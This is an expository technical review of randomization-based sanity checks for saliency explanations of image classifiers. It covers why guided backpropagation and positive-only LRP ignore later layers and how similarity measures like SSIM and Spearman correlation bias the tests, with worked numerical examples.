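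Adebayo and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving out the network. They took an ImageNet photograph x and two random vectors u and v, which stood in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v. The two products remained similar even when the random vectors changed drastically, so the photograph dominated the result. This similarity is expected. If positive and negative entries are equally likely in u and v, the product of the signed scores at pixel i is xᵢ²uᵢvᵢ, which averages to zero. The product of the absolute scores is xᵢ²|uᵢ||vᵢ|, which is large on average wherever xᵢ is large. The two maps therefore tend to have large scores at the same pixels, with signs that match only by chance.

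A reviewer thought the deeper problem was that zero is treated specially. Any method that multiplies by the input gives a zero-valued pixel a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. That makes some sense for MNIST, where zero means no pen stroke. In a photograph, zero usually means black, and there is no obvious reason why a black pixel should matter less than a grey or white one.

Adebayo and colleagues class integrated gradients and gradient times input as neither passing nor failing, and describe a conflict between how the maps look and how they rank the pixels. Sarpong and Commey cite the same paper but list both methods as passing both randomization tests. The difference depends on whether a change of sign counts as a change in the explanation, which other researchers have disputed. In a heatmap that shows only absolute values, as many do, the randomized map of the bird would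 still look fine.

### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduce their data randomization test by imagining a hospital that randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans and trains a new network on the altered data. If a saliency method gives the same map for a scan as it did for the network trained on the correct diagnoses, the map cannot have explained anything about how the scan relates to the diagnosis. The medical setting is realistic, since another team had already used guided backpropagation in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

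In this test, researchers randomly permute the labels of the training images and train the same architecture on them until it gives more than 95% of the images their shuffled labels. They then compute maps for a set of test images and compare them with maps of the same images from a network trained on the true labels. A large network can reach this accuracy on shuffled labels because it can memorise the label of each image, as Zhang and colleagues had shown, but it does no better than guessing on new images. The high training accuracy shows that training has worked. If training had failed, the test would amount to another comparison with an almost random network.

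The randomized network in the parameter test has learned nothing, whereas both networks in the data test have been trained successfully, one on correct labels and the other on labels unrelated to the images. A method could pass the parameter test and fail the data test. For example, a map might show only which pen strokes activate a network's early filters. It would change if those filters became random, but it might look the same for two trained networks with similar filters, even if one had learned to read digits and the other had memorised random labels.

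The data test also takes more computation, because it requires training a second network from scratch. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Maps from the gradient, with or without SmoothGrad, changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps changed too and broke up into more separate pieces. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign, and the digit was clearly visible in the maps from both networks. MNIST exaggerates this effect, because most of each image has the value zero and therefore gets a score of zero with any network. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst relying on visual inspection alone could conceivably mistake these maps from the memorising network for legitimate explanations.

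Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but Adebayo and colleagues count the method as failing because the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image and gave positive scores to most of the digit. This is a weaker reason than they had in the parameter test, where the higher layers had no effect on the map. A faithful map of the memorising network might also cover the digit, since the image contains little else.

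One reviewer made a similar objection to the whole test. A network may memorise that a particular handwritten 0 is labelled "7" by using the same strokes that another network uses to recognise it as a 0, in which case similar maps would be accurate for both. The reviewer still hoped to see a difference between the maps, and still wanted a fuller discussion of the test after reading the authors' reply. Unchanged maps are therefore better evidence against a method when there is independent reason to think that the two networks use different parts of the image.

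### Two models simple enough to solve

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out what several methods return for two simple models. The first is linear, f(x) = w · x, where the gradient is w. If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, so the gradient passes the parameter test. Integrated gradients instead returns a noisy version of the input.

The printed derivation of this result for integrated gradients contains a slip. The gradient of a linear function is w at every point on the path from the reference input x′ to the input x, so the average gradient is also w:

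E(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ w dα = (x − x′) ⊙ w

The paper puts wα inside the integral instead of w, and so gets (x − x′) ⊙ w/2. For the linear model 2x₁ − x₂ at (4, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, the correct scores are (8, −1), which add up to 7, the full change in the output, as completeness requires. The printed formula gives (4, −0.5), which adds up to only 3.5. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because halving every score keeps the pixels in the same order and the maps would look identical after scaling.

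The second model has a single convolutional layer. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey-scale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up everything that remains. Its gradient at a pixel away from the border is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

Here k and l each run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 wherever it was negative. The gradient depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are active. In an area of even brightness, either all nine are active or none are, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some positions may be active and others not, so the gradient varies. The map therefore traces the edges of the picture even if the filter's weights are random.

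Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not show, that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, and they see this as a reason saliency maps can mislead. A reviewer objected that a network with one convolutional layer really is a combination of edge detection and averaging, so a map that shows edges may be describing it correctly. Both points seem right, because the map is accurate for this model, but someone who saw only the map could not tell whether the filter had been trained. The example also shows that a method's test result depends on the architecture. The gradient passes on Inception v3, but here it would keep tracing edges no matter how many times someone redrew the weights.

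### Architecture and the limits of a failure

The two tests grew out of a workshop paper with a harsher conclusion. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used only the parameter test, with Spearman correlation as the only metric, on 200 images from each dataset. They concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. Even the gradient did poorly. Its correlation with the original map dropped at first but then stayed steady while they randomized the middle blocks of Inception v3. The full paper, which they wrote partly in response to criticism from Sundararajan and Taly, distinguishes between signed and absolute scores and lists the gradient among the methods that pass.

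The workshop paper also offered a possible reason for the similarity. It treats a network as lower layers g, with weights γ, followed by upper layers f, with weights θ, so that the output is f(g(x; γ); θ). Its conjecture is that an explanation depends mostly on g(x; γ), the simple features that the lower layers extract. An image network can extract useful features of this kind before training, just because of how its layers are connected. The paper cites a study by Alain and Bengio in which a simple classifier, given the features of an untrained three-layer network, misclassified only 2% of the MNIST test images.

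A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized may still reflect the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this in the full paper, and say that a method that produces such maps is suitable only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. It might help someone choose between two network designs before training, but it would not help someone who wants to know what a particular network learned.

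Passing the tests is also limited evidence. In slides for a talk about the paper, Adebayo said that the checks do not tell whether a method is good, "just if it is invariant", and that how to choose between methods that pass was still an open problem. A reviewer had warned that the tests can identify bad explanations but cannot really identify good ones, and that designing methods to pass them would not take the field much further. Another reviewer had asked which methods the paper would recommend. The published version reports which methods pass and fail but does not recommend any. Adebayo and colleagues hope that the paper will be a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

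### Later runs of the tests

In the 2022 thesis, Adebayo repeated the cascading test on VGG-16, an older image network, with 17 saliency methods. Guided backpropagation was again invariant to the higher layers, as were five other methods that alter the ordinary backward pass, including PatternNet and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The result therefore applies to a family of methods and to more than one large network.

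*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after networks were fully randomized, gradient maps kept a HOG similarity of 0.188, an SSIM of 0.353 and a signed Spearman correlation of 0.416 with the originals. For SplitLRP, another method in the same comparison, HOG was about 0.99 and Spearman about 1.00, so removing everything the network had learned made almost no difference to the map. The gradient's figures are much lower but well above the near-zero values for random noise. Its signed correlation is surprisingly high, since it fell to zero in the 2018 paper. The 2026 maps may contain absolute values, as the original gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues did, and so have no signs to change.

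*Playing the network backward* (2026) includes two methods that do not use gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate importance by hiding patches of a photograph and observing how the output changes. On VGG-16 and on a more modern transformer network, their maps kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 after full randomization, although the rank correlation was low. The software cuts the photograph into patches before it runs the network, so the patch borders appear in every map. A method can thus score high on one measure because of how it draws its maps, even if the importance scores have changed.

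Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended both tests to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. They applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three detectors, and scored the randomized maps by eye on 15 images. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the explanation method. Guided backpropagation does well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it returns the ordinary gradient. The other results are less clear, because one passage in the paper counts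 every method as passing the parameter test since the maps changed, while the conclusion describes SSD's maps as insensitive to the weights and reports that large checkerboard patterns persist in Faster R-CNN's maps as its weights become random. Because the study used so few images and such a flexible standard, it is better evidence that results vary between networks than that any one detector is easy to explain.

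## Why some explanation methods ignore the model's later layers

The last layers of a classifier turn the features found by earlier layers into class scores. Some explanation methods start from a class score and work backwards through these layers first, yet surprisingly give much the same map when the layers are random. This is mainly because of how the methods handle negative numbers on the way back.

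### Edges from an untrained filter

In the one-layer convolutional network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, the gradient traces edges even if the filter is random. For example, suppose the brightness along a row of pixels is 5, then drops to 1 and stays there. At each pixel, the filter takes the left neighbour, subtracts 0.5 times the pixel itself and subtracts 0.7 times the right neighbour. On the flat stretches it gives −1 and −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Only the two positions next to the drop give positive results, 1.8 and 3.8. The gradient of their sum is 1, 0.5, −1.2 and −0.7 at the four pixels around the drop, and 0 everywhere else. Another random filter would give different numbers and might not detect the drop, but its gradient could vary only at the same four pixels.

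The one-layer example network adds up its ReLU outputs, so the signal sent back to every active unit is +1. In an ordinary network, the later layers have weights of both signs, and the signals passed back through them partly cancel. This cancellation helps explain why the gradient map turns to noise when random weights replace Inception v3's learned ones. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals at every ReLU, which makes a deep network behave more like the one-layer example.

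### How guided backpropagation copies the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation returns for a random network. Their network has one layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All the weights come independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. If yⱼ is the jth small patch of the image and wᵢ is the ith filter, guided backpropagation gives that patch, up to an overall scale, the sum

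Σᵢ max(vᵢⱼ, 0) × [wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] × wᵢ

Here vᵢⱼ is the weight from the unit to the class score, and the square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The map adds up these sums at the patches' positions in the image.

The bracket comes from the ordinary ReLU and keeps only filters that point roughly the same way as the patch. For example, let the patch be (2, 0) and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two are active, and their average is (1, 0), which has the same direction as the patch. With many random filters, everything in the active filters that does not point along the patch cancels in the same way. The other factor, max(vᵢⱼ, 0), is never negative, so the part that does point along the patch survives. The ordinary gradient uses vᵢⱼ itself, which is negative as often as positive, so that part cancels too and leaves noise. The choice of class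 affects only the values of vᵢⱼ, and these differences average out over many filters. For every class, the result is therefore

E(x) ≈ x

This result depends on several conditions besides the random weights:

- There must be many filters for their size. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand keep the error below 0.1.
- The filters must be small and local. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise, and on a reduced photograph even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 local filters.
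- The patches must have similar lengths ‖yⱼ‖, because the sum actually approximates yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖. Otherwise dim patches come out too bright.

For deeper random networks, the proof also treats some quantities as independent that are only approximately so.

Deconvolution, an older method, discards negative signals in the backward pass but ignores whether a unit was active in the forward pass. In this network it produces noise because the sum also includes the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones. Adding max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window, makes deconvolution copy the image too, because the largest value usually belongs to an active unit.

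A trained network's weights are no longer random, so guided backpropagation and deconvolution copy only part of the image. The first filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and higher convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is the same for every class, partly because the weights into different units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar histograms. Similar histograms are weak evidence, since two lists with the same histogram can order their entries differently. Their experiments are more convincing. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching between two random classes changed the gradient map far more than the guided backpropagation or deconvolution map. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient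 map considerably but had little effect on the other two.

Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights progressively, starting from the input, and left the later layers random. Each further block of trained convolutional layers removed more background from the guided backpropagation map, but it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. This agrees with the correction to the 2018 sanity checks, in which only the lower layers affected the map.

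### Products of non-negative matrices

Some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lose the later layers in a different way, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed. These variants share out a unit's relevance among the positive contributions to it and ignore the negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

The sign ⁺ means that negative values become zero. For a given input, the fractions in this formula are fixed numbers, so passing relevance back through layer l means multiplying it by a matrix Zₗ. The matrix has no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to 1. For a network with n layers, the map is

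E(x) = Z₁Z₂ ⋯ Zₙv

where v contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for all the others.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix A, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Two classes, each with a score of 1, start from (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) |
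| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) |

The gap between the classes halves at every layer. After ten layers it is about 0.001, too small to see in a heatmap.

The two lists in the last row are also the columns of A¹⁰. A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. It can then be written as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples, and it turns any starting vector v into (γ · v)c. The starting vector therefore affects only the size and sign of the result, and software rescales a map before displaying it, which removes differences in size.

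Real layers have different matrices, and their order matters. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a weighted average of the columns of Z₁, so it lies between them, and each further layer averages columns that are already more alike. The map therefore depends on the early layers much more than on the late ones. For example, let B have columns (0.1, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4), and suppose someone randomizes the last layer, changing its matrix from A to B. The other nine matrices stay the same, because randomizing the last layer does not affect the activations below it. The first class then ends at (0.599, 0.401), almost where it was. If B instead replaces the matrix next to the input, the first class ends at about (0.30, 0.70).

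Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1 if the matrices have bounded sizes and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no nonzero position in common. The orthogonality condition is needed because the identity matrix, whose columns are orthogonal, passes each unit's relevance to a single unit without mixing. Convolutional layers come close to violating this condition. Filters of 1 by 1 pixel never mix different places in the picture, so the relevance converges only within each place, and larger filters mix places slowly.

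A theorem about infinitely many layers does not show what happens in a network with sixteen, so Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices with dimensions based on VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product all pointed in the same direction, up to the computer's rounding error.

### Tracing where the class disappears

They then used 200 images to test real networks, namely VGG-16, ResNet-50, and a small classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, they ran the cascading randomization test and also compared the maps for the correct class and a random class. In the class comparison, the failing methods' maps had an SSIM very close to 1, against 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The randomization test divided the methods into the same two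 groups. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, positive-only LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Sixt and colleagues also introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence, which shows where in the network the information disappears. It replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, sends both back towards the input, and calculates at each layer

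cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, so the layers in between have removed all information about the starting vectors except their size. In the two-unit example, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.61 after one layer and 0.999998 after ten. For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine separately at each position in the image. With positive-only LRP, the median was above 0.999999 even for the small CIFAR-10 network.

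| Method | What it passes back | Do the later layers lose their influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 | Positive shares only | Yes, by the theorem and in the tests |
| LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 | Twice the positive shares minus the negative ones | Yes, in the tests |
| PatternNet | Estimated directions of the useful signal in each layer | Yes; most of these directions are similar |
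| PatternAttribution | The same directions multiplied by the weights | Yes, in the tests |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad | The gradient without its negative or smaller parts | Yes, in the tests |
| Basic LRP | Positive and negative shares in proportion | No |
| DeepLIFT | Positive and negative relevance, which can mix | No |

The theorem directly covers only the first row. Guided backpropagation and its relatives apply a ReLU to the signal itself, so they are not products of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues for the theory of these methods. While testing guided backpropagation, they also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random.

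DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate lists, but at each linear layer it lets them mix:

R⁺(below) = W⁺R⁺(above) + W⁻R⁻(above)

W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights, and the formula omits a mask that selects units whose activity is above the reference. Negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight, and a similar rule produces the negative relevance in the layer below. To check that this mixing of signs was what kept DeepLIFT from converging, Sixt and colleagues removed it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge.

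DeepLIFT's maps can still be wrong even though they keep the later layers' influence. Adebayo and colleagues note that one version of DeepLIFT equals gradient times input in ReLU networks with a zero reference and no bias terms. The input photograph can dominate such a map, as it does with integrated gradients.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most pictures in the standard datasets contain a single object, so nobody saw that the map for another class was the same. They also think the problem may not matter for some uses. Researchers have used positive-only LRP to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence. A doctor may only need to locate those features, but the map would not help an engineer find a fault in the last layer.

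### Repairs that mix the rules

One repair uses basic LRP in the fully connected layers near the output and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers below. Sarpong and Commey describe such combinations as more faithful in practice than any single rule. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the later layers of VGG-16 does change a mixed map, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The fully connected layers can emphasise the region containing a cat, for example, but they cannot change which details appear there. This influence is even weaker in ResNet-50, because its last step averages over the whole image and every location therefore receives the same relevance vector. The last convolutional grid is also only 7 by 7, so 3 by 3 filters soon mix most of it.

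Another popular variant adjusts how much the positive contributions count. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give each input the share

(z + γz⁺) / Σ(z + γz⁺)

If the contributions are 3 and −1, then γ = 0 gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5, as in basic LRP, while γ = 10 gives about 1.03 and −0.03. As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only rule and presumably loses class information as that rule does.

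Contrastive methods subtract a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The result depends on the class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that it is a small difference between two nearly identical maps. They expect a contrastive version of excitation backpropagation to lose this dependence on the class if the network has more fully connected layers, because the method adds negative terms only in the final layer.

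Binder and colleagues see the insensitivity more favourably. They prove limits on the size of LRP scores that do not depend on the size of the weights, and say this robustness explains why LRP changes so little in the randomization test. Some of this robustness is harmless. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies every class score by ten and doesn't change the chosen class, so the map need not change. But random weights also change the relative sizes of the contributions, and therefore the chosen class. The limits don't explain the insensitivity either, because a matrix that only reorders the units satisfies the same limits for the positive-only rule yet preserves all information about the starting class.

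Keeping the negative contributions can make explanations unstable, however. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, found that a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed basic LRP's map of VGG-16 by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules. They show that the relevance basic LRP assigns can jump when a ReLU switches on. At that point the unit's positive and negative contributions almost cancel, but the rule passes back relevance in proportion to each, so large contributions cause a large jump. The positive-only rule stays continuous there. They derive all these rules from a single optimization problem, but the solution depends on a reference that the user must choose, and they say it does not guarantee faithfulness.

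### Maps of the information that gets through

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that critics have misread these maps. According to the paper, a guided backpropagation or positive-only LRP map shows which input information the network uses for its decision, not how important each pixel is.

Zheng and colleagues explain this through alignment, the cosine similarity between a map and the input. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only LRP all follow a negative filtering rule, which deletes terms that point away from each layer's activations, so what remains points more towards them. They prove that any such rule approximately returns the input in a random network with one hidden layer and many filters. Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights, but this proof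 covers any weight distribution in which every direction is equally likely. A second theorem, for deeper networks, assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors have equal lengths and are perpendicular to each other. In that case, a backward signal that matches the hidden activations gives a map closer to the input than a signal with random entries does. Alignment in one layer therefore helps alignment in the layer below, and random weights in the upper layers do not prevent this.

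Experiments on VGG-16 support much of this account. Weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which favours no direction, gave about as much alignment as normally distributed weights, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave much less. Trained networks showed less alignment than random ones, and their weight vectors were further from being perpendicular and equal in length.

Zheng and colleagues' argument against Sixt and colleagues is less convincing. They say that if the rank-1 explanation were right, no change to the upper layers should affect the map. Much of the map disappeared when they set most of the upper weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. But a cut this severe leaves matrices that hardly mix the units, which is close to the exception in the theorem. It may also remove some locations in the image entirely, and Sixt and colleagues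 had said that convolutional layers converge mainly within each location. Another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments agrees with the rank-1 explanation. They sent back only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones. From the higher layers, both gave practically the same map, as one would expect if the starting vector hardly matters.

Reading the map as a record of information rather than a set of scores fits the early layers fairly well, but it does not answer the objection that the map leaves out the later layers. In a trained network's map of a bird, the leaves and branches fade while the bird's edges remain, so the map does show something about what the filters let through. But if the upper layers are random, the map still shows what the lower layers pass up to them, even though the network can no longer use it sensibly. The map therefore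 shows information that is available for a decision, and whether the network uses that information depends on the layers left out. When a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow, both the dog and the snow may get through the early filters, and an engineer cannot tell from the map which one produced the answer.

Zheng and colleagues offer evidence that the maps relate to decisions. They fed guided backpropagation maps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier as if they were photographs and measured how much the evidence for the original class changed. The images fell into two groups, and the classifier had been right more often in the group where the evidence was better preserved. This measure predicted the classifier's errors better than a similar score based on hiding low-scoring pixels. But the classifier may be able to recognise an object from a partial copy of a photograph,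 whatever the upper layers did with the original. Repeating the test with an edge detector's output, or with a map made using random upper layers, would show whether the result depends on the trained layers.

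## Measuring whether an explanation has changed

A randomization test needs a measure of how similar two maps are, and the same explanation method can pass under one measure and fail under another. This can happen even in a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the input is x = (4, 1, 0), training produced the weights (2, −1, 3), and randomization replaces them with (−1, 3, −2).

| Explanation | Trained weights | Random weights | Spearman correlation |
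|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signs kept | (8, −1, 0) | (−4, 3, 0) | −1 |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped | (8, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient, signs dropped | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | −0.5 |

Gradient times input ranks x₁ first, x₂ second and x₃ last for both sets of weights when signs are ignored, so the method appears to ignore the weights. The order reverses between the two sets when signs are kept. The gradient alone doesn't contain the input values, and its order changes between the sets even when signs are ignored.

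*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between two maps, so a correlation of −1 counts as no change. A map in which every score had switched from supporting a class to opposing it would therefore appear not to depend on the weights.

### Signs and zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note About* to the workshop paper that preceded the full sanity checks. The workshop paper ignored the signs of the attributions, and for integrated gradients on MNIST digits it reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between maps from trained and randomized networks. When Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits and kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

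They also found a problem with the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, and the reference input was a black image, so most scores in both maps were zero by construction.

Spearman correlation gives tied scores their average position in the order. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the correlation works out at about

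ρ ≈ 3p / (1 + p + p²)

If two maps have nothing in common except a black background, the Spearman rank correlation between their absolute values is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so the maps would seem almost identical. Keeping the signs removes the problem, because the zeros then fall in the middle of the order and the other pixels land above or below them at random.

As a correction, Sundararajan and Taly dropped the signs but counted only the pixels that were not black. The correlation fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, and levelled off near 0.4. It did not reach zero because pixel brightness is a factor in both maps. When they multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors, as Adebayo and colleagues did with an ImageNet photograph, the average correlation between the two products was 0.424. A correlation near 0.4 is therefore about as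 low as this method can go on these images.

The pictures had similar problems. When Sundararajan and Taly displayed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly changed sign as more of the network became random. The maps marked whole strokes for the trained network but looked disjointed for the randomized ones. The sum of the scores also shrank, as completeness requires when the class score falls, but scaling every map to the same range hides this. They concluded only that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

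Adebayo and colleagues responded in the full paper by reporting correlations both with and without signs and by drawing some maps in two colours. They acknowledged that scaling discards the total, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the pictures. That is probably true, and it suggests choosing a measure based on how people will use the map. The unsigned correlation suits someone who sees only a heatmap of absolute values, while a developer who works with the scores can use the signs.

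Scores at or near zero also affect comparisons outside MNIST. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool that explains the predictions of machine learning weather models. Each prediction depends mostly on nearby conditions, so almost all the scores on a global map are close to zero. They compared maps with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, because the many near-zero entries would have inflated a rank correlation.

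### Flat maps and noisy maps

Measures that use the scores directly can miss a change in ranking. The maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank the pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is above 0.999 because all the scores are nearly equal. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier with built-in explanations. After full randomization, the classifier's maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals but a rank correlation of −0.163. The top 10% of locations overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

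The paper reasonably concludes that the explanations depend on the weights and that smooth maps had inflated the cosine similarity. But its figures contradict its claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive method under every measure it used. Integrated gradients had the lowest similarity, 0.628, but its top locations overlapped by 0.225, about twice as much as those of the built-in explanations.

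SSIM has a different bias, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved mathematically. For a small window at the same place in two maps A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the average score in the window and σ² is the variance, which measures how much the scores differ from that average. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the high scores in A tend to be at the same pixels as the high scores in B, and zero if the two patterns are unrelated. C₁ and C₂ are small constants.

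The first fraction compares the averages. Its absolute value is never more than 1, because 2μ_Aμ_B cannot exceed μ_A² + μ_B². The second fraction compares the patterns. If the covariance cannot be negative, this fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero, so the lowest possible SSIM is at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

For example, suppose C₂ is 0.0009 and the two maps have equal averages and a variance of 0.04 each. If the covariance is 0.02, SSIM is 0.0409/0.0809, or about 0.51. If the covariance is zero, SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01.

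A program that ignored the network and drew a random number for each pixel would produce maps with zero covariance, so it would get the best score on a test designed to catch methods that ignore the network. The theorem's assumption matters because maps with opposite patterns have negative covariance and can have an SSIM below zero. But Binder and colleagues point out that noise still scores very close to zero.

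They prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps. Before calculating the squared difference, they divide each map by the square root of its average squared score:

A / √(average of A²)

They prefer this normalization to dividing by the largest score, which depends on a single extreme pixel. With it, two unrelated maps have a mean squared difference of 2 if the scores in both maps average about zero. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value in their experiments.

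In deep ReLU networks, the gradient varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise. Its low similarity after randomization may therefore come partly from this roughness, and Binder and colleagues argue that the test cannot separate this effect from that of changing the network's weights. Running a method twice on the same network would expose one that produces random maps, because the two maps would differ, but it would not help with the gradient, which gives the same map each time.

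Researchers can also test the measures themselves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two such tests. One moves a spot across a small image in 100 steps to see whether a measure reflects the distance. The other adds increasing noise to an image to see whether the measured difference grows. Every measure passed the noise test, although SSIM and Euclidean distance varied more. A measure should be sensitive to noise, but this sensitivity also favors noisy explanation methods, because their noise counts as change.

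There is still no standard similarity measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists SSIM, correlation "or any suitable similarity metric" for the parameter randomization test. When *Hidden Monotonicity* replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG-16, only SSIM showed a change in the maps, with values of about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* leaves SSIM out, citing Binder and colleagues' finding that some structure from the input survives randomization. But that structure can affect any similarity measure, and the rank correlation the paper uses is also open to the objection about noise.

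### Averaging the noise or measuring complexity

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs to the parameter randomization test, which they call MPRT. They tested the repairs more fully in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT removes some of the noise before comparing the maps:

1. Make N copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
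2. Compute a map for each copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Randomize one or more layers, compute maps for the same copies, and average those too.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages, then randomize further layers and repeat.

Hedström and colleagues used 50 copies because adding more made little difference. They measured similarity with SSIM, used the scaling that Binder and colleagues recommend, and randomized the layers from the input upwards. They dropped the signs only for methods whose signs do not indicate importance.

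Averaging made the gradient's maps before and after randomization much more alike, as expected if noise had been lowering their similarity. It hardly changed the similarity for guided backpropagation or positive-only layer-wise relevance propagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise of this kind therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, unless much of it remains after averaging.

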